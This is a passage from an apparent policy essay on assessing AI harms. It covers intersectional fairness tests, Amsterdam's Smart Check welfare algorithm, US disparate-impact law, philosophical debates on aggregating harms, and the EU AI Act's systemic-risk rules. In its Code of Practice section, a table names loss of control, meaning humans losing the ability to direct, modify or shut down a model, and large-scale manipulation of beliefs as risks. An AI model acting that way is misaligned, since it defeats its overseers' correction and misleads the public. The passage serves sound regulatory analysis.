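The lender approves half of the women, half of the men and half of each ethnicity, so a four-fifths test gives a ratio of 1.0 for both sex and ethnicity. But the lender approves no women of ethnicity B and no men of ethnicity A, so an assessor who compares the four combinations of sex and ethnicity finds a ratio of zero.

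Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, raised the same problem in a letter to the city. He argued that reweighting might help migrants overall but leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. The law can also miss unfairness to such combined groups. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) explains that the EU's Court of Justice has so far refused to recognise discrimination on combined grounds. In several cases about Muslim women dismissed for wearing headscarves, the court declined to treat religion and gender together.

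Kearns and co-authors propose testing a very large collection of subgroups defined by combinations of characteristics. They multiply each subgroup's gap from the average by its share of the population and compare the result with a tolerance. In the lending example, each cell is a quarter of the population and lies 50 percentage points from the average, so it scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A 1% minority whom the lender always rejects would score only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With a tolerance of 0.01, the test would catch the first case and miss the second.

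The discount for small subgroups reflects how hard it is to compare them reliably with so few cases. Five yes-or-no characteristics would have divided the applicants in Amsterdam's pilot into 32 subgroups of about 50 each. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of them, each subgroup would have had only seven or eight wrong flags. Kearns and co-authors also prove that searching for the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, even when simple rules define the subgroups. Testing more combinations is still worthwhile, but no assessor can promise to have checked them all.

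### Fairness to individuals

Groups can be divided until each contains only one person. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), by Cynthia Dwork and co-authors, starts with individuals and proposes that a system should treat similar people similarly. The paper expresses this as D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d is how much two people, x and y, differ in ways that matter for the task, and D is how much the system's treatment of them, M(x) and M(y), differs. If two welfare applicants differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of being investigated may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

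The argument for this approach is that harm falls on individuals. An applicant who has done nothing wrong gains nothing when the city investigates more innocent people from another group. Yet Amsterdam could have satisfied a group test that way, closing the gap between 13.70% and 17.68% by wrongly flagging about four more Dutch applicants in every hundred. A rule that similar individuals must be treated similarly gives each applicant their own claim, regardless of the group averages.

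Defenders of group tests reply that someone still has to decide who is similar. Two applicants with the same income may differ in how many addresses they have had. If the similarity measure counts that as relevant, the city may investigate people in insecure housing more often without breaking the rule. Dwork and co-authors accept that the measure must come from outside the system, for example from a regulator, and should be open to public debate. It is also rarely possible to see a pattern in a single file. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Each parent could dispute one accusation, but no one could tell whom the system singled out without comparing families.

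The reply justifies using group tests to find harm. It is less convincing as a defence of using them as targets, because a city that aims only for equal rates can reach them by treating more people badly. Amsterdam needed the group test to discover the gap of almost two to one. It would also have needed a limit on total wrong flags to make sure that closing the gap helped anyone.

### The dispute in American law

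American officials and civil rights lawyers are now disputing a similar question. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it, unless the employer can justify it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate this approach as far as possible. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the executive branch, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) interpretation of the law is unconstitutional. Its opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. According to the Justice Department's summary, the EEOC's interpretation pressures employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results.

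Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the doctrine's central question is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. On this view, the group comparison serves individuals, because it exposes tools that reject qualified people for irrelevant reasons.

Disparate impact remains law in employment. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains, and employers can still be liable. Workers can still bring their own claims, according to a lawyer quoted by SHRM, the human resources association. The EEOC, the main agency behind the four-fifths rule, is close to dropping it. The agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its part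 of the Guidelines, effective January 2027, but had not yet done so, the National Law Review reports. Other agencies could continue to use the Guidelines, although the federal personnel office removed them from its own regulations on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the US federal regulation on equal credit has expressly excluded disparate impact since 21 July 2026. An American bank with the name-matching fault described earlier would therefore not break that regulation merely because nearly all the victims were immigrants. Fair housing groups have sued, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the written arguments to continue until 12 January 2027.

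Colorado's legislature has also moved away from a focus on groups. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and called for annual impact assessments. The state repealed the act on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the replacement law drops both duties but keeps requirements for disclosure and record-keeping. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

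Companies in Colorado can still be liable under the state's older anti-discrimination law. But the new act mainly gives rights to individual consumers, who learn that an automated tool influenced a decision. They usually can't find out how the tool treated everyone else.

### A community that can refuse

"Applicants with a non-Western nationality" is a statistical category. Its members have the same entry in a database field, and most have never met. Members of a community can discuss a plan and speak through representatives, so they can object as a group to being assessed at all.

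In autumn 2021, Amsterdam presented its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other stakeholders. The city used fewer variables and dropped age in response to the members' comments, but they remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

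The 3% figure somewhat overstates the Council's case, because Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes. But the Council was objecting to a harm that comparisons between groups cannot detect. If the model led to needless investigations of 30% of men, women, migrants and Dutch nationals alike, it would be fair by the city's measure. The Council was asking whether welfare recipients as a whole should bear that burden. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, wanted to know whether the model was to her advantage or disadvantage.

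The city went ahead despite the Council's call to stop. De Koning thought the Council would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm but does not mention that call. The members influenced the variables but not whether the project continued.

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) offers a stronger approach, under which states should consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions to obtain free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. This approach is difficult to apply to welfare. Amsterdam had around 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and a committee of 15 cannot consent for all of them, let alone for people who have yet to apply. A veto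 could also block a system that would spare some applicants an unjustified investigation.

These difficulties count against giving such a committee the final decision, but they don't justify treating its refusal as one more comment on the design. The city could have agreed to answer the Council's objection in public and put the project to a vote of the elected city council before the pilot. Instead, council members learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin. EU law would not have required the city to do much more. Lasek-Markey and Hogan point out that the AI Act recommends involving affected people in fundamental rights assessments but does not require it.

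## Whether many small harms outweigh one large harm

Amsterdam hoped that Smart Check would keep some people out of debt collection, but it would also have put others through needless investigations. Anyone judging this tradeoff needs a rule for comparing serious harm to a few people with lesser harm to many. Canada's questionnaire adds up all the answers, whereas Mantelero's method rates each right separately, so mild effects on some rights can't offset a grave effect on another. Philosophers have debated such rules since the 1970s, mostly using invented rescue cases in which nobody disputes the facts.

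### One technician against millions of viewers

The best-known case comes from T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can't free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a large audience is watching a World Cup match with an hour left. Jones's injury will not get worse if he waits.

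If harms can be added up, whether rescuers should free Jones at once depends on how many people are watching. Suppose his hour of pain is as bad as five million interrupted viewings. Rescuers should then free him at once if the audience is four million and leave him there if it is six million. Under Scanlon's theory, contractualism, the size of the audience doesn't matter. Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) that contractualists consider an action right if and only if it is justifiable to every person, which means that no individual could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Objections must be personal, so a viewer can complain about missing fifteen minutes of football but not on behalf of the whole audience, and no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's.

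Bertram doubted that this case reflects common convictions, although he accepted that some Harvard philosophers might switch off the match. Most later writers assume that Jones should not have to wait.

### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977) went much further than Scanlon in *Should the Numbers Count?*. He imagined having a supply of a life-saving drug and six patients who will die without it. One patient needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one patient and fifty.

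Taurek argued that David would wrong nobody by taking the drug if he owned it, and that a third party may do whatever David may. He also disputed the claim that five deaths are worse than one. David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?", because each of the five would lose one life, just as he would, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. Taurek thought that people who add such losses together treat human beings like valuable objects in a burning house.

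He did accept one way for numbers to matter. Suppose the residents of a volcanic island buy a rescue ship together, and none knows where on the island they will be when the volcano erupts. They could all agree that the captain should sail to the larger group, because that policy gives each resident the best chance of rescue. Residents who already live at the sparsely populated southern end would have no such reason to agree.

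The main reply came a year later. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) argued that permission to favour oneself is personal. A man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but it does not follow that a bystander may save that man's arm and let the stranger die. Parfit also held that equal concern for each person is a reason to count numbers: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Nor did Parfit find the idea of a sum of suffering mysterious. Someone can sensibly judge that fifty headaches over a lifetime would be worse than a single migraine, despite never feeling all fifty at once. If suffering at different times can be summed in this way, so can the suffering of different people.

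Chappell (2025) argues in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* that torturing five people is five times as bad as torturing one, because each of them matters independently.

*Don't Count on Taurek* objects instead that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. For example, he would flip a coin between saving David and saving the five, and also between saving David and saving any four of the five. Yet he would surely save all five rather than only four of them. If saving David is exactly as good as saving five and exactly as good as saving four, then saving five should be exactly as good as saving four. Taurek could answer that he flips the coin because he has no reason to prefer either side, not because the two outcomes have equal value, but he would then need another way to explain why saving five is better than saving four.

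Still, *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that with a million people on one side and a million and one on the other, the value of giving everyone a chance by tossing a coin may outweigh that of saving one more life. This is a reason to weigh fairness against numbers, but it doesn't justify ignoring numbers altogether.

Parfit's reply is convincing where the harms are equal, as in the drug case. It doesn't settle Jones's case, because each viewer would lose far less than Jones. Parfit conceded that the side with more total suffering might not always have the most urgent claim.

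### Four rules for combining harms

Suppose someone must choose between two options, each of which leaves some people with a loss. Let hᵢ be the loss to person i under an option. The four main rules for choosing are as follows.

| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | Choose the option with the smallest total loss | Minimise Σ hᵢ |
| Smallest worst harm | Choose the option under which the hardest-hit person loses least | Minimise max hᵢ |
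| Extra weight to the worse off | Multiply each loss by a weight that is higher for people who are worse off, then add | Minimise Σ wᵢhᵢ |
| Limited aggregation | Leave out losses that are too small compared with the largest loss on the other side, then add the rest | Minimise Σ hᵢ, counting only hᵢ ≥ r × H |

In the last row, H is the largest loss anyone would suffer under the other option, and r is the fraction of H that a loss must reach to count. For example, when r is one tenth, losses smaller than a tenth of H don't count.

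Utilitarians simply add up the harms, while Scanlon's test in its basic form amounts to choosing the option whose worst harm to any one person is smallest. Limited aggregation owes much to Frances Kamm, whose "Principle of Irrelevant Utilities" excludes some gains and losses as too small to matter when others have far more at stake. For example, if only one of two people can be saved, Kamm would not let a third person's sore throat decide which one. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which measures the strength of a person's claim by how much they stand to gain from help and how badly off they would be without it. The formula above leaves out the second factor for simplicity.

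Suppose that one person will die 40 years early unless many others each lose one minute of life. Forty years contain 40 × 365.25 × 24 × 60 = 21,038,400 minutes, so under simple addition the losses are equal at about 21 million people. For the weighted rule, let the weight be 5 for a person who loses 40 years, 2 for ten years and 1 for one minute. The table shows how many people must face a smaller loss before their combined losses outweigh the one early death.

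| Rule | Each loses one minute | Each loses ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | More than 21 million | More than 4 |
| Smallest worst harm | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Extra weight to the worse off | More than 105 million | More than 10 |
| Limited aggregation (r = 1/10) | No number is enough | More than 4 |

Giving extra weight to the worse off raises the number of small harms needed to outweigh a large one, but enough small harms still would. With a weight of 1,000, it would take 21 billion people losing a minute each to balance one person losing 40 years. That is more people than are alive, but the principle is the same. Anyone who thinks that no number of lost minutes could justify taking 40 years from someone has to reject adding up harms in that case, whatever the weights. Minimising the worst harm avoids this result, but it would let a billion people lose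 ten years each to save one person from losing 40.

That rule also has two versions, which can conflict. Parfit asks whether to save one person with arthritis from going blind, or many blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the larger loss, so a rule about losses favours saving the one person. But anyone who isn't helped will end up both blind and arthritic, so a rule about people's final condition gives the one person no priority.

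Limited aggregation is the only view whose answers in both columns of the table match what many people seem to believe. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) reports an online survey that asked 532 people about similar cases. About 64% thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving one life, but that preventing mild headaches never could. Another 31% would save the life in both cases, and only 4% thought that preventing enough of either harm could take priority. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence of what the wider public believes.

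Supporters of limited aggregation still have to explain which smaller harms count against a larger one. Voorhoeve asks whether a person facing the smaller harm could decently avoid it rather than save a stranger from the larger one. A person may spend their savings on avoiding paraplegia rather than on saving a stranger's life, so paraplegia counts against death. Headaches do not, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one. Taurek relied on the same sort of permission to conclude that a bystander need not save the stranger. Voorhoeve uses it only to decide which harms to add up, which is much easier to accept. But the test does not give a precise value of r, and even Kamm argues that paraplegia does not count against death in every kind of decision.

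### Objections to limited aggregation

Critics of limited aggregation object that adding an option can reverse the choice between two others. In Voorhoeve's own illustration, a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion severed fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but a severed finger is too small a harm to count against a death. A rescuer who can prevent only the paraplegia or the severed fingers should therefore save the fingers. If the rescuer could instead save one person's life, the fingers no longer count and the rescuer should prevent the paraplegia, even though the life still goes unsaved. Pairwise comparisons also form a cycle, in which the fingers outweigh the paraplegia, the paraplegia outweighs the life, and the life outweighs the fingers.

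Voorhoeve replies that in ordinary morality, too, an option you don't choose can change what you should do. You are allowed to keep your spare room empty rather than take in an asylum seeker for several months. Then an old friend, whom you once promised a long stay, asks to come. You can't refuse merely because you like your privacy, but you could refuse in order to house the asylum seeker. By the same reasoning, saving fingers would be disrespectful to the dying person, while preventing paraplegia would not.

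This shows that such a reversal can be reasonable. It is less useful to a risk assessor, who rarely has a complete list of options and would have to accept that one missing option might change how the others rank.

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, accepts replies of this kind but gives other cases he considers far more damaging. Suppose ten severe impairments outweigh one death, ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, and mild impairments are too small to count against a death. A lifeboat can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten people facing severe impairment, and it sets off towards the 100. The crew then learns that the larger group also includes someone who is dying. If a harm counts only when it is close in size to the largest harm anywhere in the case, the 100 mild impairments no longer count. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death,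 so the crew has to turn round. They abandon the larger group because they learned that it includes someone in greater need.

The formula in the table avoids this result because it compares each harm only with harms on the other side. But then identical harms can count on one side and not on the other. Suppose one side has one person facing death and one facing mild impairment, and the other has ten people facing severe impairment and a billion facing mild impairment. The single mild impairment counts because the worst harm opposite it is severe impairment, while the billion mild impairments don't count because they are opposite a death. If the choice between the death and the ten severe impairments was already close, the single mild impairment could tip it in favor of the first side, despite the billion mild impairments on the other. Tomlin had been ready to accept limited aggregation until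 he found these cases. Mann has since responded by defending and extending limited aggregation in *The relevance view*.

Limited aggregation is also hard to apply to a budget. Tomlin imagines a hospital with $1 million, two patients who need operations costing $500,000 each, and a billion people who need headache pills costing a tenth of a cent each. The hospital could split the money between the groups, paying for one operation and half a billion pills. Limited aggregation was designed for choices where only one group can be helped, so it doesn't settle how to divide the money.

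Voorhoeve's main real-world example is a budget in which minor and serious treatments competed. In 1990, officials setting priorities for Oregon's Medicaid programme, which covers poor families, used cost-effectiveness to rank tooth capping above treatment for life-threatening appendicitis. The public was outraged. Voorhoeve takes this as support for limited aggregation, though people who always put preventing the worst harm first would have been just as angry. The episode is therefore clearer evidence against simply adding up harms than for any particular alternative.

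Joe Horton has attacked limited aggregation with cases that involve risk and a series of decisions. To illustrate the problem, suppose a billion people have headaches, and a pill that cures a headache has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing the person who takes it. Each person could sensibly take the pill, since people accept similar risks when they cross the road. But a health service that gave everyone the pill would expect to cause one death while curing a billion headaches. If limited aggregation forbids that policy, it is odd that a billion acceptable decisions would have the same result. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises without any risk, and blames the principles that require a series of choices to match a single choice.

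Horton also claims that limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". According to Hart's *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, some versions of the view let a losing group become the winner when both groups gain claims, even though the loser's new claims are fewer and weaker, much as in Tomlin's case of the billion. On other versions, two groups that each lose to a rival can win when they are combined and compared with their combined rivals. Hart considers the first result devastating but avoidable, and thinks the second has to be accepted but is tolerable. A University of Manchester overview of the debate still treats it as an open question whether limited aggregation is compatible with theories like Scanlon's, which start from individual complaints.

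### Prospects beforehand or harms that result

In the headache pill case, none of the four rules specifies whether a person exposed to the risk has a complaint about the small chance of death or about the death itself. Philosophers call judging by each person's prospects beforehand *ex ante* and judging by the resulting harms *ex post*. Frick (2015) defends the *ex ante* approach in *Contractualism and social risk*.

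Rüger sets out Frick's central example. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint, by prospects | Strongest complaint, by results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
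| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 known children die | Certain death | Death |

Someone who judges by prospects prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. Someone who judges by results prefers Vaccine 1 to both others, because about 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, even though nobody yet knows which ones.

Frick argues for Vaccine 2 by considering one child at a time. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to one child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, while Vaccine 2 gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average. A doctor who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. Whatever happens, the doctor can tell each family that the choice was in their child's interest when it was made. Scanlon originally judged such choices by their results, but changed his position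 and credited an early version of Frick's article for the change.

Judging by prospects makes it very easy to justify imposing a tiny risk on a great many people. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) discusses cases by Michael Otsuka in which a government can prevent a catastrophe in two ways. In one, Bob Johnson loses his leg. In the other, a dust cloud is released over 40 million Californians and kills exactly one of them, who has an unidentified genetic predisposition. If losing a leg takes 2 points from Bob on Ann's scale, each Californian's complaint is 10 ÷ 40,000,000, or 0.00000025 points. Bob's complaint is eight million times as strong, so the dust cloud passes the test. It fails when judged by results, because one Californian will lose 10 points and Bob would have lost only 2.

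The number of people exposed doesn't affect the result of the prospects test. A one-in-a-million risk of death gives each person the same small complaint whether a thousand people face it or a billion, although expected deaths rise from 0.001 to 1,000. Contractualists could try to correct this by adding up the small complaints, but then they would have to add up the football viewers' complaints too. Otsuka answers that the cases differ because one real Californian will die, whereas no viewer suffers anything like Jones's pain.

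A risk that passes the prospects test can sometimes pass the results test too. If the only alternative to the dust cloud were another person's certain death, judging by results would give no reason to reject the cloud. But wherever the alternative is a smaller harm to each person, a single predictable death is enough to rule the risk out. This could rule out many ordinary activities, including driving, since somebody will die on the roads this year and no individual would lose as much from a ban. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles which refuse to add harms either add them in a disguised form or would forbid all risky conduct.

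Frick's critics focus on the weight his view gives to ignorance. In Rüger's version of Vaccine 3, doctors have tested every child and identified 1,000 whom the vaccine cannot save, but have then lost the names in a computer failure. The vaccine still cannot save 1,000 children, but each child now has only a 0.1% chance of being one of them, so Frick has to permit a vaccine that he would forbid if the computer had not failed.

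In a starker case from Rüger, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose between one shot that will kill Zeta and 25 shots that will disfigure everyone else, lowering each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists would save Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows whom the single shot would kill. Counting death as 0, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10 = 9.62 if you choose the killing and (25 × 9.5 + 10)/26 = 9.52 if you choose the disfigurements. Judged by each hostage's prospects, you should therefore choose the killing. It is hard to see why hiding the victim's identity should make the killing right.

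Steuwer takes a position between the two camps. Steuwer thinks choosing the dust cloud is wrong because the Californian with the genetic predisposition already exists and would certainly die, even though nobody knows that person's name. If a giant roulette wheel picked the victim at random after the decision, nobody would face more than a one-in-40-million chance of death, and Steuwer would allow exposing the Californians to that risk. Otsuka would spare the Californians in both cases.

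In a further variation, 40 million guns each have an independent one-in-40-million chance of firing at the Californian below, so there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies. Some philosophers who judge by results count a death only if it is certain to happen, but Steuwer points out that this makes too much depend on trivial possibilities, such as a coin landing on its edge and sparing everyone. A better version multiplies the complaint by the probability that anyone dies, so the hardest-hit Californian would have a complaint of 0.63 × 10 = 6.3 points, still over three times Bob's.

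The choice of test also affects compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging a risk by people's prospects cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities should receive reasonable compensation. On that test, a victim has no complaint on which to base a claim if the risk was in everyone's interest beforehand.

Frick partly answers the charge that his view rewards ignorance. He permits doctors to go ahead without identifying the doomed children when the test would be very expensive, because there are justifiable limits on what anyone must spend to find out more about each child. That reasoning does not excuse an organisation that could identify the likely victims cheaply but chooses not to.

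## Society as a whole: systemic risk in EU law

The debate about Jones and the football viewers assumes that every loss belongs to a particular person, but some harms from AI are hard to divide among individuals. If AI-run accounts swing a close election, no voter suffers an injury comparable to Jones's, yet most people would want an assessment to count the damage. The EU's AI Act tries to cover such harms through its rules on systemic risk.

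### Harm without a complainant

Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and classifies it as individual, collective or societal depending on who holds that interest. If a biased facial recognition system leads police to stop the wrong man, he suffers an individual harm, and such harms to people of his skin colour add up to a collective harm. The system also causes societal harm because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

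Her second example is the use of personal data to manipulate voters, which damages democracy. Her third is AI that helps officials decide on benefits, tax fraud or an offender's risk of reoffending. The officials who sign these decisions may not understand the system well enough to check it, and a backlog of cases leaves them little time to do so. Public bodies then become less accountable for whether their decisions are lawful. This harms the rule of law, in which even people who never go to court have an interest.

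EU law relies heavily on individuals to challenge harmful practices, and Smuha explains why they often won't. For example, a political consultancy might buy data on two million shoppers and use AI to send each of them tailored messages before an election. Most of the shoppers would never find out. One who did might win €50 in compensation after paying a lawyer €3,000. Others wouldn't mind, because they agreed to share their data in return for a discount. The election result would also affect voters who were never in the database, but none of the rights they could enforce in court would have been infringed.

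Smuha looks to environmental law for a remedy, because pollution has the same features. One discharge into a river may be harmless while a thousand are not, the damage can take years to appear, and it reaches people far away and people not yet born. The EU therefore protects the environment in ways that don't depend only on residents being willing to sue. Developers of major projects must assess the environmental impact and let the public comment, and a European agency publishes independent environmental data. Any member of the public can request environmental information from an authority without giving a reason, and in principle can challenge certain decisions in court without proving personal harm. Smuha proposes equivalents for AI, but notes that the EU has not fully put the right to go to court into practice and that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill.

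In 2021, Smuha criticised the Commission's newly proposed AI Act for giving citizens no right to complain to the authorities and for banning manipulative AI only where it caused physical or psychological harm. The final Act of 2024 lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, whether or not the breach affected them. Its ban on manipulation still requires significant harm to a person or group of people.

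### Whether societal harm is only delayed individual harm

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that society is a separate victim, arguing that societal harm is just individual harm that is delayed and spread thinly across many people. On this view, a manipulated election matters because of what the winners do afterwards, such as cutting a benefit or jailing a journalist. If someone added up every citizen's losses over the next thirty years, there would be no further harm to count.

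Smuha's account contains a reply to this objection, though she does not discuss it in this form. Suffering discrimination and living in a society that discriminates are setbacks to different interests, and a person can experience the second without the first. She therefore calls societal harm *sui generis* (of its own kind) and refers to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought of society as an entity in its own right. She also draws on the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who argues that AI can destabilise the social and moral foundations that make it possible to protect individual rights.

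The sceptic seems right that an interest in living in an equal society is still an interest of individuals. Joseph Raz's account of group rights already allows for this, so Smuha doesn't need Durkheim's stronger claim.

The main difficulty with the sceptic's view is practical, because nobody can do the calculation it requires. Suppose an honest election would have produced a government worth €100 a year more to each of ten million people. The manipulation then costs €1 billion a year, but an assessor cannot find that figure before release, and no citizen could prove afterwards that they had lost €100. The assessor can, however, test whether the system can run 100,000 convincing fake accounts. Even someone who agrees with the sceptic therefore has good reason to count damage to elections directly, as a stand-in for losses that nobody can estimate. An assessment that also added the later losses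 to individuals would count some of the harm twice.

### The AI Act's definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk, and each phrase of the definition narrows or widens the range of harms that count.

| Phrase | What it does |
|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Limits the term to risks from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models |
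| "of general-purpose AI models" | Leaves out single-purpose systems, such as credit scoring or a dam controller |
| "having a significant impact on the Union market" | Ties the risk to effects within the EU |
| "due to their reach" | Allows wide use of the models to be the source of that impact |
| "or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Covers harm that has not happened yet, but not far-fetched possibilities |
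| "on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" | Lists four interests, some of which belong to individuals |
| "or the society as a whole" | Adds harm to society as an alternative, so the other four need not suffer |
| "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain" | Requires that the harm could spread, for example through the many products built on one model |

The Act doesn't define "society as a whole". Recital 110, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, mentions negative effects on democratic processes and public and economic security. It also mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community. "As a whole" can therefore refer to a single city, which would count as a group in earlier sections.

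The definition of harm to society refers to the market because the EU adopted the Act mainly under its power to regulate the internal market. Read literally, the phrase excludes a model that disrupts an election in Kenya but has no effect in Europe. The definition is concerned with harm to European society, even though people use the same models worldwide.

The word "specific" may exclude the 100 deaths a year caused by the medical chatbot. The chatbot harms public health, and if it runs on one of the most advanced models, that model's provider has systemic risk duties. But if weaker models make the same mistakes about doses, the deaths are arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities.

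The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths, a share of the population or a probability. The Act does set a numerical threshold for the computation used to train a model. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Providers of models with systemic risk must then evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The EU turned to a code of practice to set a limit on the risk itself.

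### Four named risks and a limit that providers set

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, covers systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may still indicate what the world will come to expect of frontier developers.

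Signatories identify risks in two ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares the Code with companies' own policies. They conduct a structured search for risks that the particular model might pose, and they must always include four listed risks. The Code does not specify who would be harmed by each of the four, so the last column below is an interpretation.

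| Named risk | What the provider looks for | Whose harm it mainly counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help with attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials | The people killed or injured, possibly worldwide |
| Loss of control | Humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Possibly everyone alive |
| Cyber offence | Help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Everyone who depends on the systems attacked |
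| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Society, through its elections and public decisions |

Manipulation is the only named risk that mainly concerns a shared interest. Signatories must also consider a longer list of possible risks, including harm to democratic processes, economic security and public mental health, and the concentration of power. A provider may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk from the concentration of power and end its assessment there, but it cannot do that with biological weapons. The Code therefore gives priority to four risks and leaves it to providers to judge whether most other harms to society need further assessment.

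Providers must also set acceptance criteria, which define when they will treat a risk as acceptable. For each of the four named risks, they define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. They explain which safeguards each tier calls for and why the remaining risk would be acceptable, leaving a safety margin. They then judge the risks separately and together, although the Code gives no formula for combining them. A template that the evaluation group METR (2025) drew mainly from the Code also has a place for estimating when a model will reach the next tier.

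If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. This is stricter than Article 27 or Canada's questionnaire, neither of which stops a project, however bad the result. But under the Code, each provider chooses its own limit. Two companies with equally capable models could set different tiers, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the Code, as long as the AI Office accepted their reasons.

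The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also uses the term "systemic risk" without defining it. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These duties depend on how many people a service reaches, whereas the AI Act's systemic-risk duties depend on a model's capability. Each year the services must assess four groups of risks, one of which covers civic discourse, elections and public security. They do not have to set acceptance criteria, but they must take reasonable and effective measures against the risks, pay for an independent audit each year and give approved researchers access to data. The audits and data access come closer to the public monitoring that Smuha wanted. If the AI-run accounts from the election example were active on one of these platforms, the platform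 would have to consider their effect on the vote, even though the campaign firm behind them would not.

### Measuring a shift in opinion

A provider that sets tiers for manipulation needs a way to measure it, and recent experiments give very different results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 20,000 text conversations about policy. The models moved people's views about 5 points more than the humans did. The study tested persuasion once a conversation about politics was under way. Tadepalli (2026), who describes the study in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of comparable AI persuasion outside such studies.

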